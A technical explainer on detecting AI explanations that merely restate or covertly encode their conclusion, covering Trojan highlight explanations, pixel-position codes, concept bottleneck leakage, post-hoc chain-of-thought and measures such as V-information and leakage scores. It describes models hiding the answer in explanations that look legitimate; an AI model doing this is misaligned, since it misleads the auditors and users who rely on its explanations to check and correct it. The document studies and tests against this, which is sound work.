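# Detecting explanations that restate the conclusion they claim to justify

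## What it means for an explanation to restate its conclusion

An AI system can explain its answer with a list of features it detected, a passage of written reasoning, or scores against a set of criteria. People use these explanations to judge whether to trust the answer. An explanation restates its conclusion when the only support it offers for the answer is the answer itself, stated openly or in coded form, which gives the reader no reason to believe it.

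StrategyQA, a dataset of true-or-false commonsense questions that take several steps to answer, includes a question about whether the actor Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The correct answer is True. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, a paper on scoring written explanations, compared several explanations of this answer. One lists facts from human annotators: Chuck Norris is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. Another reads, in full, "The answer is True." Both lead to the right answer, and the second does so faster because it requires no inference, but a reader who doubts the answer can find no separate claim in it to dispute. Jiang and colleagues also generated what they call vacuous explanations, which merge the question and its answer into a statement, here roughly that Chuck Norris could ride a horse. This statement also only repeats the answer,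 even though it doesn't contain the word "True".

### Input, explanation, conclusion

Every case in this field has an input (the question about the horse), a conclusion (True) and an explanation offered as the link between them. Three kinds of AI system make this structure explicit.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a concept bottleneck model as one that maps the input to concepts people can interpret, then predicts the output from those concepts. A model that identifies birds might first predict whether the bird in a photograph has black wings and a hooked beak, then predict its species from these values alone. The concept values are the explanation. If the model gets the wing colour wrong, a person can correct it and see whether the predicted species changes. This correction only makes sense if the value labelled "black wings" represents wing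 colour, but training can push information about the species into that value.

A chain of thought is text that a language model writes before its final answer, usually as a series of steps. For the horse question, it might contain the annotators' facts followed by "so the answer is True". The answer may have been fixed before the model wrote the first step, so the chain of thought did not necessarily produce it, although readers tend to assume it did because it comes first.

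Reward models score responses, and developers use the scores to train and evaluate language models. In a rubric-based reward model, a rubric generator writes explicit criteria for a prompt, and a judge, usually another language model, scores each response against them. For a medical question, one criterion might be that the reply states the maximum dose. The conclusion is the verdict on which response is better, and the criterion scores are the explanation for it. If the generator's input includes which response people preferred, its criteria may only describe that response.

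### Three questions

The subject involves three questions: whether the explanation contains the answer, whether the system had settled the answer before it produced the explanation, and whether a person or program built the explanation from the answer. In practice, more than one of these is often true of the same explanation, but one can be true without another, and a test for one may miss the others entirely.

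A pupil might work out 17 times 6 by writing 60 + 42 = 102 and then answer 102. The last line of the working contains the answer, but the pupil did not know the answer beforehand and so could not have written the working to fit it.

A language model can settle on True as soon as it has processed the horse question and then write some accurate remarks about horses and riders that would suit either answer. Although the answer came first, a reader could not infer it from the remarks. The model did not derive the remarks from the answer either, because it would have written the same text if it had settled on False.

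Suppose a rubric generator sees the response that human annotators preferred and turns two of its features into criteria: stating a dose and naming a source. Although the rubric came from the preferred response, a reader couldn't tell from the criterion scores which response won, because the rejected response also meets both criteria. The annotators have already chosen, but the verdict to be explained is the judge's, and the judge has not reached one yet.

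The pupil's working is a good explanation, so a yes to one of these questions is only a reason to look closer. Problems begin with label leakage and post-hoc rationalization. Label leakage is information about the conclusion that an explanation carries beyond what its stated content warrants. Post-hoc rationalization is producing reasons to fit a conclusion that the system reached by other means.

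### Other ways for an explanation to fail

Restatement is easy to confuse with faults that call for different remedies. If a model justified its answer by falsely claiming that Chuck Norris had been a jockey, the claim would support the answer if it were true, and a reader could check it. "People can ride horses" is incomplete on its own because it omits that Chuck Norris is a person. Even the annotators' facts do not spell out each step of the reasoning, as Jiang and colleagues note, but the facts still partly support the answer.

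Unfaithfulness is harder to separate from restatement. Subhash and colleagues define faithfulness as the degree to which an explanation captures the model's true decision-making process. Plausibility, a separate property, is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. A model might answer True because most training questions beginning with "could" had that answer, then give the annotators' facts as its explanation. That explanation is plausible but unfaithful. An auditor who wants to know how the model works should reject it, but it gives real reasons why True is correct, so a student of horse riding can still learn from it.

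Conversely, an explanation can be faithful by the usual definition and still be empty. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) examined systems in which one component, the selector, highlights some words of a text and another, the predictor, classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had counted such highlights as faithful because the predictor provably receives nothing else. But the selector can make the decision itself and signal it through the pattern of highlighting, for example by marking words at the beginning of a review for one class and at the end for the other. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To check whether it could happen, they trained a separate classifier to recover a system's decisions from the positions of the highlights alone. On IMDB film reviews, where guessing gives 50% accuracy,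 the classifier reached 69% for one system and 54% for another. This shows that the positions carry information about the decision but, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, does not prove that the predictor uses it.

They describe a second failure that involves no code. The selector bases its decision on one passage but highlights another, chosen to lead the predictor to the same conclusion. The highlighted passage may look reasonable to a human reader even though the decision wasn't based on it.

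### Circular arguments and valid ones

Someone who sees only the explanation, and not the input, can predict the conclusion both when the explanation is good and when it merely restates the conclusion. Anyone who accepts the premises of a valid proof must accept the theorem, so the proof determines its conclusion as completely as "The answer is True" determines the answer to the question about the horse. Predictability alone therefore cannot identify restatement, and every test needs a reference point, such as an estimate of how much the stated content ought to reveal, or a comparison with an explanation known to be empty.

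Philosophers have long called this problem begging the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry takes its example from Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century logician: unlimited freedom of speech must benefit the state, because it is in the community's interest that everyone may express their sentiments without limit. The premise and the conclusion are the same proposition in different words. The argument is valid, since every proposition follows from itself, so the entry classes the fault as epistemic, not logical. In another version, the conclusion is built into a single term. For example, someone argues that capital punishment is wrong because it requires murdering human beings, when the debate is about whether an execution counts as murder. A concept that covertly encodes the label works in much the same way.

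The best-known empty explanation comes from Molière's 1673 comedy *The Imaginary Invalid*. In a mock medical examination, the examiners applaud a candidate who says that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power of inducing sleep. Elanor Taylor's *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* presents the main objections as a dilemma: either the virtue is just the fact that opium reliably puts people to sleep, which makes the explanation circular, or it is some further entity, which is mysterious.

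Taylor also gives reasons to judge the phrase "dormitive virtue" less harshly. It at least directs attention to the opium instead of the sleepers or their surroundings. It is also more acceptable in explaining why Laura fell asleep faster than Sarah, if only Laura took opium, which has a dormitive virtue. Whether an explanation is informative can therefore depend on the question it answers, so a test has to specify that question and what the audience already knows.

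### The human reader

The best-known evidence that people can overlook an empty explanation is a photocopier experiment reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people at a university copying machine and asked to go first. Some heard no reason. Others heard "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone who wants a copier and which the paper calls redundant in the information-theory sense. A third group heard "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

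| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour. Popular retellings tend to leave out that it had no effect for a large one.

The result is also uncertain because each small-favour group had only 15 or 16 people. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), pooled both sizes of favour and found that the empty reason raised compliance by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 11. Replications have had mixed results. In 1985 the psychologist Valerie Folkes did not reproduce the result in three further studies at copying machines; Langer's group replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018), in *Simple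 and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, knew of only one published direct replication. After excluding 34 of 163 participants, it found that the empty reason had an advantage of 0.67 standard deviations over no reason. Looser replications gave effects between 0.15 and 0.43. In their own trial, Heino and colleagues sent 280 students text reminders to wear a motion sensor, and adding a reason made no detectable difference, but these were real reasons rather than empty ones. The copier study is also limited because a person may let a stranger go first out of politeness, without accepting the reason as an explanation.

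More direct evidence comes from *Tautological formal explanations* (Aslanov and Guerra, 2023), in which students in Chile and Russia rated explanations from 1 to 7. One item said that alcohol promotes cancer because it is a carcinogen, which just means something that promotes cancer. Chilean students gave such disguised tautologies about 4.1 on average, against 3.2 for open ones ("because it is a substance that promotes cancer") and 5.5 for proper explanations, such as damage to the DNA of cells. The Russian averages were about 4.5, 2.7 and 5.5. Readers can evidently tell an empty explanation from a real one to some extent, but a technical term narrows the gap in ratings. Students who knew what the term meant did not rate the disguised versions detectably lower, though the study had little statistical power to find such an effect. *Whispering sweet nothings*, a review of home-loan disclosures,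 similarly notes from earlier research that circular explanations are hard to catch when the restatement uses sufficiently different words.

Comparing explanations helps children detect circular ones. Mills, Danovitch and colleagues (2017), in *Children’s success at detecting circular explanations and their interest in future learning*, found that children of 6, 8 and 10 all preferred the non-circular explanation when choosing between two, but the youngest were less consistent when rating explanations one at a time. The identity of the speaker can cancel this advantage. Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, gave 143 children aged 4 to 6 one explanation from a voice assistant and one from another child. The children favoured the assistant's initial explanation whether or not it was circular. Adults may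 well do better, but a modern language model provides both a plausible tone and a trusted source.

### Measuring information

Many tests replace the reader's impression with a quantity from information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty about a conclusion Y, in bits, from the probability p(y) of each possible value:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A true-or-false question with even odds has an entropy of 1 bit. If True has a probability of 90%, about 0.47 bits remain. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing the explanation E reduces that uncertainty:

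I(E; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | E)

With even odds, "The answer is True" removes the whole bit, provided that the statement is reliable. A valid proof does the same.

Mutual information disregards how hard the information is to extract. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an enemy's encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the enemy's plans and are useless without the key. Their remedy is to specify a family V of models that may do the reading. Usable information, or V-information, is then:

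Iᵥ(E → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | E)

Here Hᵥ(Y | E) is the average uncertainty that the best model in V has left after receiving the explanation, and Hᵥ(Y) is the same quantity for the best model without it. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) sets out a version for single cases, which is negative when the model would have predicted better by ignoring what it received.

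The restriction to V also explains why proofs are valuable. A theorem follows from its axioms, so without the restriction, a proof adds zero bits for someone who has the axioms. But real readers have limited powers of deduction. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets, notes that transforming data cannot create information but can make existing information more usable, and a proof does this for its reader. Similarly, if the horse question already fixes the correct answer, no explanation, good or bad, can add mutual information about that answer beyond what the question provides.

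One can therefore ask how much usable information an explanation provides beyond the input X, a conditional quantity that *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also defines:

Iᵥ(E → Y | X) = Hᵥ(Y | X) − Hᵥ(Y | X, E)

This makes the input the reference point, which helps but does not solve the problem. As Jiang and colleagues point out, an explanation can still score very high simply by restating the label. Choosing V is also difficult. A weak family may miss a label that the explanation contains in coded form. A very strong one may answer the question from the input alone, so even a genuine explanation appears to add nothing.

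## How training for accuracy puts the answer inside the explanation

When an explanation hides the label, the developers usually didn't intend it. They usually build one component that produces the explanation and another that predicts the label from it, then train the two together for accurate predictions. If the first component can work out the label itself, encoding the label in the explanation is often the easiest way to raise accuracy. The simplest systems with this flaw explain a prediction by revealing a few features of the input, such as pixels of an image or words of a review.

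### A code made of positions

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, analysed systems like those of Jacovi and Goldberg, with a selector that reveals some features of the input and a predictor that sees a blank marker in place of each hidden one. Training adjusts both components to maximise the average of

log q(y | revealed features) − w·R(s)

Here q is the probability the predictor assigns to the correct label y, s records which features the selector revealed, and R(s) is a penalty that grows with their number. The weight w controls how strongly the penalty favours short explanations.

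Jethani and colleagues proved that if the input fully determines the label, and there are no more classes than features, the best-scoring selector reveals at most one feature. Suppose each image has ten pixels and shows one of ten digits. The selector can identify the digit from the whole image and reveal a single pixel to encode it, such as the seventh for a 7 or the tenth for a 0. The predictor then reads the digit from the pixel's position and ignores its brightness. Ten positions, plus the option of revealing nothing, give eleven possible signals, which is enough for ten digits. Revealing the six pixels that distinguish a 3 from an 8 would not improve the prediction and would incur a larger penalty.

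This also happens in practice. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image, Jethani and colleagues trained a published method called L2X to reveal only one pixel of each image. Its predictor reached 96.0% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for a model that saw the whole image. The brightness of one pixel is not enough to identify ten digits that accurately.

When the input leaves the label uncertain, the selector can transmit class probabilities instead of a single label. There are more than 300,000 ways to reveal at most two of 784 pixels, and each can stand for a different set of probabilities.

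### Predict, select, predict

Jacovi and Goldberg use the term "predict-select-predict" for a system whose selector makes an unstated prediction before it chooses which words to reveal. Even if the selector doesn't use those words as a code for its prediction, they can look relevant when the decision was based on other words.

Their example is an invented review in which the reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is short. Suppose that "Iran" is strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data, and that the developers trained the selector to imitate human highlighting. The selector predicts "negative" because of "Iran" but highlights "disappointed". That word is normally weak evidence, since people also write "not disappointed", but it becomes reliable if the selector highlights it only after predicting "negative". Changing "Iran"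 to "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction, and the highlight would not show a reader why.

Jethani and colleagues describe a medical version. For patients with chest pain, cardiac imaging may best predict the risk of death when the level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, while a chest X-ray may be more informative when the level is normal. The selector can read the troponin level, reveal the appropriate image and leave troponin out, even though troponin matters for every patient. Jethani and colleagues proved that the training objective favours leaving out features that only determine which other features matter. In synthetic data with one such feature, three jointly trained methods revealed it between 24% and 62% of the time.

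Training the two components separately does not necessarily help. FRESH, one of the systems Jacovi and Goldberg examined, is trained this way, yet the positions of its highlights still predicted its decisions with 11% accuracy on a 20-class dataset, where guessing gives 5%. The effect is small, but a selector that has learned the task can still reach a decision before it chooses what to highlight. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a highlight can serve as a true summary only if the selector has no access to the task, and they knew of no such system.

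They propose reversing the order instead. In "predict-select-verify", the predictor classifies the full text, the selector looks for a highlight, and the system checks that the predictor gives the same answer from the highlight alone. This does not reduce accuracy because the decision uses the whole text. The highlight is now openly a post-hoc explanation. It shows that the highlighted words suffice for the answer, but not that the original decision depended on them.

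Another approach is to restrict how the explainer can encode the answer. In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) trained an explainer to pass words from a text to a simple classifier that stood in for a lay reader. To stop the pair from learning what they call a trivial protocol, they banned very common words and gradually hid the original classifier's prediction from the explainer, which saw it only 20% of the time by the end of training. The messages were also unordered sets of words, so word order could not carry information. But an explainer that reads the text can often work out the prediction anyway, and can still signal it through its choice of words. Jacovi and Goldberg, for instance, predicted one system's decisions on film reviews from length and counts of punctuation marks and capital letters. Accuracy was 57.8% when these were taken from the system's highlights and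 51.2% when they were taken from the full texts.

### Testing a selection with random masks

Training a fresh predictor on the revealed features and measuring its accuracy fails as a check on the selection, because the new predictor can learn the same code. *Don't be fooled* (2023) also raises this objection. Using a model trained on complete inputs avoids that problem, but that model was not trained on blanked-out features and may respond to them unpredictably.

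Jethani and colleagues propose a remedy, EVAL-X, which trains an evaluator on inputs in which a coin flip decides whether to hide each feature. Because the flips are independent of the image, the pattern of revealed pixels carries no information about the digit, and the evaluator has to learn from the pixels' values. The tester then gives the evaluator the pixels the selector chose. Jethani and colleagues also built a selector, REAL-X, that learns alongside a predictor trained on random masks, so the predictor never learns to infer the answer from which features the selector picks. They compared REAL-X with two published methods, L2X and INVASE, and with a jointly trained counterpart, BASE-X.

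| Method on MNIST | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X falls almost to the level of guessing. On chest X-rays, two radiologists ranked the four methods by whether the revealed regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

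A drop under EVAL-X is not always evidence of a code. Jethani and colleagues observed that INVASE tended to reveal much the same pixels for every digit, and a fixed pattern cannot signal which digit is shown. Part of INVASE's drop may come from the evaluator, which was trained on masks that revealed about half the pixels and rarely, if ever, on very sparse ones. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X against separate models for every possible subset of features and found only small underestimates, but the data had 11 features, while the digit images have 784.

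EVAL-X can also miss a restatement. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a method that creates artificial explanations by picking words according to how strongly they are associated with the label a classifier has already predicted. On film reviews, selections of 10 to 100 words scored above the cutoff for detecting encoding, although the method used only the classifier's predicted labels. Words such as "wonderful" predict a positive review, so an evaluator that uses the words' values has no basis for penalizing them, even if the method picked them because the label was already positive.

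*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) seeks a general account of where this extra predictive power comes from. It defines encoding through conditional dependence: a selection encodes the label if knowing which features the selector chose gives information about the label beyond what the features' values give. In the ten-pixel example, the choice of the seventh pixel identifies the digit, although the pixel's brightness reveals little about it. The definition also covers the review of the film about Iran, because the choice of "disappointed" reveals a verdict that the word alone does not support. It therefore applies both to arbitrary codes and to relevant-looking features chosen for a hidden reason. Puli and colleagues also found encoding in explanations generated by a large language model, so the problem is not limited to trained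 selectors.

### Three ways to train a concept bottleneck model

A concept bottleneck model has the same two-part structure, but the code is in the concept values instead of the choice of features. An encoder g turns the input x into concept values, and a predictor f turns those values into a label. Human annotations c give the true value of each concept, so training can penalise the encoder for getting them wrong. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) describe three training methods in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, where L_c is the loss for errors in the concepts and L_y is the loss for errors in the label.

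| Training | Encoder g minimises | Final predictor f minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_c(g(x), c) | L_y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | L_c(g(x), c) | L_y(f(g(x)), y), with g fixed |
| Joint | λL_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y) | the same sum, at the same time |

In independent training, the final predictor learns only from the annotators' true values, so it cannot learn a code in the encoder's output. Sequential training does not reward the encoder for transmitting the label, but the encoder's continuous outputs still vary with other properties of the image, and the final predictor can learn to use that variation. Parisini and colleagues note that earlier work found about as much leakage in sequential models as in joint ones.

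Joint training rewards the encoder directly for helping to predict the label. The weight λ sets how much concept accuracy counts. At λ = 0, the concept annotations have no effect, and the model is an ordinary neural network whose intermediate values are labeled with concept names. A large λ heavily penalizes distorting a concept but, as the next example shows, doesn't prevent it.

### A concept that is always right and still gives away the label

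Take two concepts, c1 and c2, each true half the time and independent of the other. The label y is true if at least one of them is, so y = c1 OR c2. Suppose the encoder outputs these values for c1:

| c1 | c2 | Label y | Soft value for c1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | False | 0.1 |
| False | True | True | 0.4 |
| True | Either | True | 0.9 |

Thresholding the soft value at 0.5 always gives the correct c1, so an auditor who checks concept accuracy finds 100%. But the same value also gives the label without error if the threshold is 0.25.

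The label is true three-quarters of the time, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. The true value of c1 provides 0.31 of those bits, because the label is certain when c1 is true and equally likely to be true or false when c1 is false. The soft value provides all 0.81 bits, so it leaks the other 0.5.

This affects anyone who tries to correct the model. Suppose the final predictor applies the 0.25 threshold to c1 and ignores c2. When only c2 is true, a user who sees 0.4 for c1 might reasonably change it to 0, because c1 is false. The predicted label then wrongly changes from true to false. If the user makes this accurate correction every time, the model's accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

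The example also shows why a larger λ may not stop leakage. Suppose c2 is missing from the list of concepts, so the final predictor sees only c1. Without a code, it has to guess whenever c1 is false, and its average logarithmic loss is 0.347. With the code, the loss can fall to nearly zero. Raising c1 from 0.1 to 0.4 in a quarter of cases adds only 0.101 to the average concept loss, so joint training favours the code as long as λ is below about 3.4. If the encoder uses 0.10 and 0.12 instead of 0.10 and 0.40, the added loss shrinks to 0.0056, and λ would have to exceed about 60 to outweigh the benefit of the code. The final predictor then has to respond more steeply to the smaller gap, but ordinary training does not prevent that.

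Parisini and colleagues trained models on this OR task with both concepts in the list, so the concepts were enough to predict the label. At λ = 1, the values for c1 still varied with c2 and the label, while concept accuracy at the 0.5 threshold was essentially the same as in a model with hard concepts. At λ = 0.01, the distribution of values for c1 looked more like the label's than the concept's.

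### Four causes of leakage

Parisini and colleagues varied the design of models across synthetic and real datasets to find out what makes leakage worse. They measured how much more information each learned concept contained about the label, and about the other concepts, than its true value would.

One cause of leakage is weak concept supervision. Leakage fell as λ rose, but it levelled off above zero. When λ exceeded about 10, training sometimes failed, and on one synthetic task only three of five runs exceeded 90% label accuracy. Ordinary accuracy figures may not reveal that λ is too low. On images of simple 3D shapes, models with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01 both predicted every concept and label correctly. When Parisini and colleagues replaced all the predicted concepts with their true values, the first model's accuracy did not change, but the second's fell by 67 percentage points.

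Leakage also grows when the encoding can express more than the concept requires. An annotation such as "has a hooked beak" is yes or no, while a probability between 0 and 1 leaves room for extra information. Some models pass on logits, the unbounded numbers that a model normally converts into probabilities. Even at their best setting of λ, these models leaked more than models that passed on probabilities.

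A third cause is a list of concepts that omits something the label depends on. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't on the list. If the biopsy image contains any evidence of spread, training can encode it in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then unknowingly changes the model's information about spread. When Parisini and colleagues deleted concepts from five datasets and trained models at three values of λ, leakage rose in 14 of the 15 combinations.

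Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, show how large the effect can be. They classified images of clothing into ten types using eight broad concepts, such as "Tops", which cannot separate T-shirts from pullovers and shirts. A predictor given the true concepts reached 60% accuracy. A jointly trained model with soft concepts, which are scored as decimals, reached 91%, close to the 93% of an ordinary network, and got 97% of its concepts right. Its explanation for a pullover would be "Tops", but the information that identified the pullover must have been in the decimal scores. When they replaced those scores with the true concept values, accuracy fell to 60%.

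The last cause is a final predictor that is too simple for the task. Designers often choose a linear one, which adds up weighted concept values, because people can read the weights. Suppose the label is true when exactly one of two concepts is true. No weighted sum of two yes-or-no values can compute this, but the encoder can compensate by adjusting the values it outputs. It could output 0.1 for each concept when both are false, 0.55 for each when both are true, and 0.95 for the true one and 0.45 for the false one when they differ. A threshold of 0.5 still classifies every concept correctly, and the label is true whenever the sum exceeds 1.25. The weights look simple because the encoder has already worked out whether exactly one concept is true. When Parisini and colleagues modified three synthetic tasks by adding terms that a linear predictor could not handle, leakage rose in seven of nine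 combinations, and strong concept supervision generally did not offset the increase.

### Concept embeddings and side channels

Some designs compensate for missing concepts by passing more information about the image to the final predictor. For each concept, a concept embedding model computes two vectors from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent". It also predicts the probability that the concept is present, mixes the two vectors in that proportion, and passes the mixture to the final predictor. The concept loss applies only to the probability, so the vectors can carry almost any other information about the image. Parisini and colleagues cite an experiment on bird photographs in which removing up to 90% of the concepts left the accuracy of such models essentially unchanged. This is hard to explain if the predictions depended mainly on the named concepts.

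When a user corrects a concept in these models, the final predictor switches to the vector that matches the corrected value, and that vector may itself contain the label. Some training schemes make random corrections so that the model will respond well to them later. Parisini and colleagues found that this can teach a model to put more information about the label into whichever vector matches the true concept. A user's correction then improves accuracy partly because it selects a vector that contains the answer. They found this effect in two of five datasets, and it was stronger when random corrections were more frequent.

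A side channel is a separate, unnamed route from the image to the label. It keeps the extra information outside the concepts, so an auditor can see how much the model depends on it. Kalampalikis and colleagues added one to a model that restricted which classes each concept could affect. "Tops", for example, could affect only the classes for tops. On the clothing task, the model reached 92.4% accuracy with the side channel and 57.1% without it. True concepts support only 60% accuracy, so at least 32 points came from information outside what the concepts mean.

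The final predictor may stop using the concepts at all, and then correcting them has no effect. To discourage this, Kalampalikis and colleagues switched off the whole side channel at random during training. The more often they did so, the more the model relied on its concepts and the more it gained from corrections.

Their restricted links also seemed to prevent leakage even with soft concepts, since the model without a side channel stayed below 60% accuracy. But they define leakage only as accuracy above what true concepts support. A model that predicts some labels badly from its concepts and recovers others through leaked information could stay below that limit, so the result rules out only a large leak.

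### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the training objective itself is at fault, so addressing the causes above through careful design may not make ordinary training safe. The concept loss requires each value to contain enough information to predict its concept, but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. In an extreme case, a single value could encode the entire image and still satisfy the loss perfectly.

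Training increases I(Z; C), the information that a component Z has about its concept C, but nothing limits I(Z; X | C), the information Z has about the input X beyond that concept. A real bottleneck would reduce this second quantity to zero.

Leakage does not seem to come only from the pressure to predict the label, because models also keep details that don't help with it. Almudévar and colleagues tested this with images of 3D shapes whose orientation was irrelevant to the label and absent from the concepts. The concept layer of a standard model still removed about 21% of the uncertainty about orientation, beyond what the concepts revealed. An ordinary network removed 43%, so concept training reduced the excess information but did not eliminate it. This supports the view that extra information is present by default and that training for accuracy then makes use of some of it.

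The missing objective term makes leakage possible everywhere, but the amount varies widely with the data. On photographs of birds and other animals, the same measure for label-relevant details outside the concept list was below 4%, about the same as in an ordinary network.

### What hard concepts and an information penalty cost

Hard concepts remove the difference between 0.1 and 0.4 by rounding both to "no". If the encoder and final predictor are also trained independently, the encoder never receives the label and the predictor never receives a continuous value, so Parisini and colleagues treat such models as free of leakage by construction. Rounding alone gives weaker protection, because a jointly trained encoder could still pass on the label by getting a few concepts wrong in a systematic pattern. The standard bird dataset, for example, has 112 yes-or-no concepts, and fewer than eight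 bits are enough to identify one of its 200 species.

Almudévar and colleagues instead keep continuous values and add a penalty to the training loss:

γ Σ D_KL( p(z_j | x) ‖ q(z_j | c_j) )

The first distribution describes the value z_j that the encoder produces from the image, and the second describes the value predicted from the true concept c_j alone. D_KL measures how far the first departs from the second, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty reduces to the squared distance from a fixed target, +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. In the OR example, c1 is false in the cases that received 0.1 and 0.4, so the penalty would pull both values to the same target. The encoder also adds random noise to each value, which makes any small remaining gap harder to read. This addresses the weakness of simply raising λ.

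The table gives label accuracy from experiments by Almudévar and colleagues, who deliberately left relevant concepts out of every dataset. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain images of objects, CIFAR-10 contains everyday photographs, CUB contains birds and AwA2 contains other animals. Both hard-concept models also learn how concepts depend on one another.

| Label accuracy (%) | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 |
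|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100.0 | 100.0 | 72.1 | 77.4 | 91.6 |
| Soft concept bottleneck | 99.9 | 100.0 | 73.8 | 77.6 | 91.1 |
| Hard concepts, autoregressive | 24.2 | 29.7 | 68.9 | 75.5 | 89.9 |
| Hard concepts, stochastic | 24.2 | 29.7 | 62.3 | 73.5 | 91.8 |
| Penalty, low γ | 92.7 | 100.0 | 72.4 | 78.3 | 90.6 |
| Penalty, high γ | 24.9 | 30.1 | 70.5 | 73.5 | 88.7 |

Accuracy drops sharply on MPI3D and Shapes3D because the listed concepts carry little information about the label in those datasets. Hard concepts and a strong penalty reach nearly the same accuracy by different means, which suggests that the concepts support an accuracy of roughly 24% to 30%. Almudévar and colleagues therefore argue that the drop is not a defect of the method, since the rest of the accuracy came from information that was not in the explanation. On the photographs, where the concepts are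 more informative, accuracy usually fell by a few points and sometimes not at all.

Hard concepts can reduce accuracy even when the list of concepts is complete. In the bird experiments of Kalampalikis and colleagues, the 112 concepts fully determined the species, yet two hard-concept models were 67.0% and 70.6% accurate, compared with 73.8% for a soft-concept model. Rounding discards the difference between a beak that is probably hooked and one that certainly is, and some researchers regard passing on that uncertainty as harmless. Hard concepts can also be more accurate. When the same researchers predicted whether a face was smiling, the autoregressive hard-concept model was 81.4% accurate and the soft one 79.3%.

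A designer can't assume that a model trained with the penalty has stopped leaking. At low γ on Shapes3D, the concept layer removed only 2.5% of the uncertainty about label-relevant details outside the list, down from 18% in the standard model, yet the model still predicted every label correctly. Evidently, even a small leak can be enough to convey the answer. On CIFAR-10, the strongest penalty reduced the figure only from 18.5% to 17.6%.

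Parisini and colleagues recommend training several final predictors, from linear to complex, on the annotators' true concepts before choosing an architecture. If a complex predictor is accurate but a linear one is not, the linear one is likely to cause leakage. If none is accurate, the list of concepts is probably incomplete, and a soft model that matches an ordinary network's accuracy is likely using information beyond its stated concepts.

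This check needs concept annotations, which many newer models don't use. For these models, a language model generates the concepts, and an image-and-text model scores how closely each photograph matches each one. The final predictor then learns from those continuous scores, which amounts to sequential training with soft concepts. Parisini and colleagues suggest testing such methods first on datasets where people have annotated the concepts.

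## Measuring how much of the label a concept layer carries

An auditor of a trained concept bottleneck model can't rely on concept accuracy to detect a leak. In the OR example, concept accuracy was perfect even though the soft value for c1 revealed the label. The auditor has to compare what each learned value reveals with what the true concept would reveal. Several measures are designed for this comparison, but they use different baselines and can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

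### Two scores based on mutual information

Parisini and colleagues use the true concept as the baseline. If ĉᵢ is the model's value for concept i and cᵢ is the annotators' value, the concepts-task leakage score is:

CTLᵢ = max( 0, I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ; y)/H(y) )

A concept may legitimately be informative about the label, so only the excess counts. Dividing the excess by the label's entropy H(y) gives it as a share of the label's total uncertainty, between 0 and 1. The formula sets a negative difference to zero because it means the model has learned the concept badly, which is a separate fault. A model's overall score is the average over its concepts.

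In the OR example, the true value of c1 provides 0.311 of the label's 0.811 bits and the soft value provides all of them, so:

CTL₁ = (0.811 − 0.311) / 0.811 = 0.62

The interconcept leakage score applies the same idea to pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max( 0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)) )

The subtracted term accounts for real relationships between concepts. Birds with black wings often have black tails, and the score should not penalize a model for learning this. Averaging over pairs gives a score for each concept and then for the model.

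Suppose the model in the OR example outputs exactly 0 or 1 for c2. The true concepts are independent, so the subtracted term is zero. The soft value for c1 has an entropy of 1.5 bits. It reveals c2 whenever c1 is false, which is half the time, so it carries 0.5 bits about c2. The score is 0.5/√(1.5 × 1), or 0.41. The first score also included this half bit, because the label equals c2 whenever c1 is false.

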